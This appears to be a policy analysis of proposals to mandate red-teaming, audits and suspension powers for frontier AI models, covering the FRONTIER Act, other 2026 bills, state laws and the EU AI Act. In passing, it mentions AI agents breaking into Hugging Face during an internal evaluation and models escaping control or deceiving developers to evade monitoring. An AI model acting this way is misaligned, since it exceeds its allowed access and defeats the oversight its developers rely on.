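In October 2023, President Biden created the first federal duty to report red-team results with Executive Order 14110. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government steer industry for national defense and demand information from companies. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections for model weights, and their models' results in red-team tests.

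The order required reports more clearly than it required tests. Until NIST finished its testing guidance, a developer had to hand over the results of any relevant red teaming it had done, so a developer that had done none had nothing to hand over. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The department didn't publish the companies' results, so outsiders can't tell whether the order led to any extra testing.

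Critics also doubted that a Korean War law about military supplies could support a permanent reporting system for commercial software. Congress could settle that doubt with a statute, which a new president couldn't cancel on the first day in office.

After the revocation, the administration focused on winning the AI race against China and removing rules it considered burdensome, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. States kept passing their own AI laws.

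### Five proposals

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Five proposals from that year would do the most to change how developers test frontier models. None had become law by December 5.

| Proposal | Status | Main check on a model | How the government could stop a model |
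|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft, June 2026 | Licensed auditors, twice a year | No section on suspending models |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 23 | Licensed assessors, at least twice a year | Order from the commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked October 16; Anthropic is revising it | Registered evaluators without a license | Only through a court |
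| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft, December 2 | Government evaluators inside companies | Emergency power over dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Announced for introduction in the Senate, December 3 | Government approval before release | Refusing approval |

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress.

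Anthropic circulated its bill confidentially before Politico published it. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Anthropic had lost two models for 18 days in June because of a letter, so its preference for a judge is understandable. A judge would also be a useful check on an official with a grudge. But the government might have to prove its case within days, using classified tests it doesn't want to disclose.

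The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released an outline in November and asked experts for comments. The sponsors want safety frameworks, incident reports, and the power to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the full draft on December 2. Evaluators who work inside a company can retest a model whenever it changes, so a fixed retest interval matters less under this design. But they need somewhere to report bad results, and their agency needs enough staff to keep them at the company.

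Senator Adam Schiff made a similar argument in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted the law to require them at every company. His MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service reported on December 3, goes further by requiring approval before release. The definition of a release is critical under any approval system, because a developer that needs approval only for new models has a reason to label as many changes as possible "updates."

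### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* and the bill that grew out of it, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925. Four other members from both parties joined Obernolte and Trahan as sponsors, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026).

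Both texts define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute to the harm in certain ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack by itself, or escaping its developer's control. Each large developer would have to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for finding and reducing such risks.

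| Question | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an outside check? | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before | Yearly audit: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Licensed assessment: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Who does it? | An independent verification organization that CAISI has licensed | Yearly audit: a qualified outsider. Assessment: an organization that the Commerce Department has licensed |
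| When? | Every six months, or more often if CAISI requires it | An audit every year; an assessment report at least every six months; extra assessments on order |
| What is the standard? | The developer's framework, and benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | The same, with federal minimum requirements for the framework |
| Who sees the result? | CAISI, and state attorneys general who ask | The Commerce Department; state attorneys general who ask; the public, with redactions |
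| What follows a bad result? | CAISI can refer violations to the Attorney General | Fines of up to $1 million a day for violations; suspension if the danger is imminent |

Under both, the developer picks and pays its own assessor, an arrangement that Gujarat had to abandon. The FRONTIER Act partly makes up for this. The assessor has to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it. An assessor can also lose its license if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer failed to act.

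The bill's terms for repeat testing are fairly good. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to replicate a finding, check a fix, or follow up on an incident or a substantial change to the model. An assessor that concluded an earlier clean finding no longer held would have seven days to report it. Brundage and colleagues wanted findings to lapse in much the same way.

The schedule is still slow for AI. If a developer releases a new model every four months and the assessor reports every six, about one model in three will be replaced before a scheduled report. The first report could also take a while. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year to hire an assessor once it had licensed the first one with room for a client. Even with no delay in licensing, the hiring deadline would fall about 18 months after the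 bill became law, and by then a developer at that pace would have released at least four more models.

The FRONTIER Act uses the word "red-teaming" only once, in the list of subjects on which states could no longer impose new duties. Developers would have to explain how they assess dangerous abilities and use outsiders to check the results, but an assessor could in principle do its whole job by reading documents and running benchmarks. Whether anyone would have to red-team a model therefore depends on the Commerce Department, which would set the minimum requirements for assessments. Congress could avoid this uncertainty by writing a short red-teaming specification into the bill.

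Funding is another problem. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, ten times what Congress gave it for 2026. The FRONTIER Act moves the work to a new under secretary for AI security but authorizes no money for it. Its registration fees would cover only the cost of the registration system.

### The power to suspend a model

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, calls the FRONTIER Act "a visibility bill at heart" that now includes a strong enforcement power. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that a company uses only internally. Covering internal models matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

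A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary decided in writing that there was no time. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

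This process is much more orderly than the one that took Fable 5 off the market. The secretary would have to describe the danger, say what would end the order, and notify Congress within three days. No other part of the government could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter cited a rule about military intelligence, and a future secretary might likewise cite another danger to avoid the new procedure.

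### California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment by the time it releases a model, and say how far outsiders were involved. It also has to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law doesn't require outside testing or set a minimum standard for tests. A developer can comply by stating that no outsider took part, though that may embarrass it if its competitors all hired testers.

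New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May.

The federal proposals borrow heavily from these laws. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the research group Future of Privacy Forum, found some differences in the June draft. For example, the draft left out the state laws' requirement that a catastrophe come from a single incident, and it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The FRONTIER Act includes both and adopts New York's 72-hour deadline.

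The effect of a disclosure law also depends on how officials carry it out. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and colleagues, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. If the state accepts a one-sentence summary of a risk assessment, other governments that copy its law may get equally brief summaries.

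### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act is more direct about red teaming than any of these laws. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce those risks. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't set a number of attempts or a retest interval, and a developer can use its own staff. A voluntary code of practice is more detailed and calls for outside evaluators in many cases. Since the largest American developers sell in Europe, they must already by law red-team their biggest models, so a similar federal duty would add less cost than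 it might seem.

### What a frontier law leaves out

None of this would do much to get the water utility's pump agent tested. Its vendor probably built the agent on someone else's model, so the vendor wouldn't count as a frontier developer. An attack that emptied one town's tank also wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act unless it seriously hurt more than 50 people.

Congress would have to regulate by use to cover such systems, and it already does so to a limited extent for water. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their computers and controls. The utility certifies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it has done the assessment, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test the system by simulating an attack.

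In March 2023, the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry groups sued, a court put the requirement on hold, and the agency withdrew it that October. A duty to red-team AI agents at water plants would therefore need clear authority from Congress, along with money for towns that can't afford a test.

### Delay and cost

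Opponents say that a mandate would slow down a technology that people benefit from now. Doctors, programmers and defenders of computer networks can't use a model while it is in review. If the government is slow to approve models, officials have little reason to speed up, because they are blamed for disasters but not for delayed benefits.

The cost of the audits themselves is a weak objection to the FRONTIER Act. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. The companies that need one have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so three years of audits would add at most 0.15% to that spending. The bill also doesn't delay releases, since a developer can publish its required report on the day it releases the model.

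Delay is a serious objection to requiring approval before release. Suppose a model would bring society $20 million in benefits a day and has a 5% chance of a disastrous flaw, which a review has a 50% chance of catching. A 60-day review would cost $1.2 billion in lost benefits, so it is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than $48 billion. For a 10-day review, the threshold is $8 billion. How long a review people will accept therefore depends on how large a loss they think frontier models could cause.

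Congress could give reviewers a deadline and let the developer release the model if they miss it. That would prevent endless delay, but an agency without enough testers would then let dangerous models through by missing the deadline. A deadline makes sense only if Congress also pays for enough staff to meet it.

### Large companies and new ones

OpenAI asked for mandatory rules in September 2026. A skeptic would be suspicious of this, because a company with thousands of employees can afford lawyers and auditors and may welcome a law that burdens a competitor with 30 employees. Large companies would also have the most influence over the detailed rules, because they employ most of the people who understand them.

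The FRONTIER Act exempts a startup from audits until it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds, though the startup still has to publish a report about a new frontier model. In any case, a firm that can pay for 10^26 operations isn't a small business in any ordinary sense.

The exemption creates a different problem, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on a model but sold almost nothing would need no audit, however good the model was at hacking. The bill would also let the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, then in three years a model as capable as today's smallest frontier model will need only 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and its developer would have no duties under the bill. A test of abilities, such as the classified threshold the NSA uses in the voluntary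 framework, would avoid this. Congress could also let officials lower the computing threshold when they have evidence that smaller models have become dangerous.

OpenAI's request is weak evidence for or against the rule. A company can want a rule for selfish reasons and still be right about it, particularly if its competitors would otherwise gain by testing less.

### Models that anyone can download

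A mandate raises the same problem for open models as liability does, because a developer can't monitor or switch off other people's copies. A university would probably stop publishing its models if the law required it to do both.

The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses the release of model weights. Releasing them counts as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish a new report. A suspension order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with it, and would cover altered versions of the model. But the order couldn't recall copies that other people had already downloaded, so testing before release matters more.

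Leading open models from abroad are a harder problem. The Center for American Progress counts the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among those developing frontier models. The bill applies to foreign commerce, but a Chinese company with no American staff or assets could ignore a fine. Opponents argue that strict American rules would then push users toward models that nobody in the United States had tested. This would be a strong argument against long delays before release, but a weaker one against reports and audits, which don't keep American models off the market. Operators of power and water systems could also refuse to use any model, foreign or American, without a test report.

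### Constitutional limits

Courts haven't decided how the Constitution applies to most of these proposals. A developer could challenge a mandate under the First Amendment. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code, and a developer could argue that publishing a model's weights deserves the same protection. Judges are especially wary of laws that require permission before someone publishes, so this argument would be strongest against the MONITOR Act's approval system if that system covered open models.

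Reporting duties are easier to defend in court, but judges could still strike them down. In 2024 another appeals court found that parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation probably violated the First Amendment. The government has more freedom to require factual information about a product's safety. A count of successful attacks on a model looks more like a crash-test result than an opinion about hate speech, but a developer's view of which risks to society are "acceptable" might not.

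Placing government evaluators inside a company raises a Fourth Amendment question, because the amendment limits searches of business premises. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest records without first giving the hotel a chance to contest the inspection before a neutral decision-maker. The rules are looser for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but AI may not qualify. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, and a quick way to contest an inspection would help the law survive a Fourth Amendment challenge.

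The FRONTIER Act's limits on court review could also cause problems. A developer couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary issued a final one, except by arguing that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the provisional order lapsed after 45 days, the developer might never get an ordinary review of the facts. That is a long time to lose a product on one official's decision. Letting a judge review the order after a week or two would be only a small burden on the government when its evidence was good.

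### Passing on paper

A mandate may also lead companies to run token tests only to satisfy the law. Critics can also argue that nobody can measure with any confidence how likely a test is to catch a flaw, so Congress would be requiring tests of unknown quality.

The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, and a developer can pass easily if that framework is undemanding. The Commerce Department's minimum requirements would limit this problem, as would the licensed assessors, who judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate.

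The bill considers protection adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. If one is worth $10 billion to society and the other $500 million, the first passes and the second fails, although they are equally dangerous. Economists would find this sensible, since society gives up more by losing the first model. But an assessor can't observe a model's expected benefits or its risk, and a developer will always have an optimistic forecast of the benefits. A developer could also pass without using an inexpensive safeguard that would have halved the risk. The law would work better if it also required developers to take any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented.

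The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) asked the Senate in a September letter for government-set standards and mandatory, independent audits. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen were among the groups that signed the letter. Government standards would help against weak frameworks, but they can become outdated. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would require a yearly review of the framework rules and take away the licenses of assessors whose methods technology has made obsolete.

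Even with these defects, a mandate would be no worse than having none. Under even an imperfect assessment, someone outside the company would ask for its test logs every six months, and OpenAI's logs contained warnings that its leaders missed. The case for a mandate depends on whether assessors can read such logs and whether anyone has to respond. The FRONTIER Act is fairly strong on both points, since it gives assessors access to unredacted records and gives the developer 14 days to say what it will do about each recommendation.

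### Who sets the rules, Congress or the states

Developers would rather follow one federal law than fifty state laws, which is reasonable because a model is the same in Illinois as in California. If five states each required a separate $500,000 audit, a large developer could easily afford the $2.5 million, but the audits would occupy five teams of scarce testers who would mostly repeat each other's work.

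States answer that they acted while Congress didn't, and that a weak federal law could leave people with less protection than they have now. The ARI coalition wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, as the SAFE AI Act would. The administration has pressed for a single national policy. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has outlined six principles for governing frontier AI, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

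Obernolte and Trahan have narrowed their approach. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June draft would have put a three-year block on state rules for developing models. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act would block only state requirements for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children, and set terms for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also sue to enforce the federal rules.

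The narrower clause has no end date, so Congress would have to pass another law if the federal system failed. It also blocks "new substantive obligations" without defining "new". If the word covers duties that states imposed before the federal law passed, California's would end at once, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. Until they did, the public could get less information than it does today.

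Congress could fix the gap by leaving state laws in force until the first federal assessments are delivered. After that, every state could accept the federal audit as proof of compliance on the points it covered, and states that wanted more tests could pay for them themselves. Developers would avoid most of the repeated work, and a state such as Illinois could still ask for a test that federal officials had not considered.
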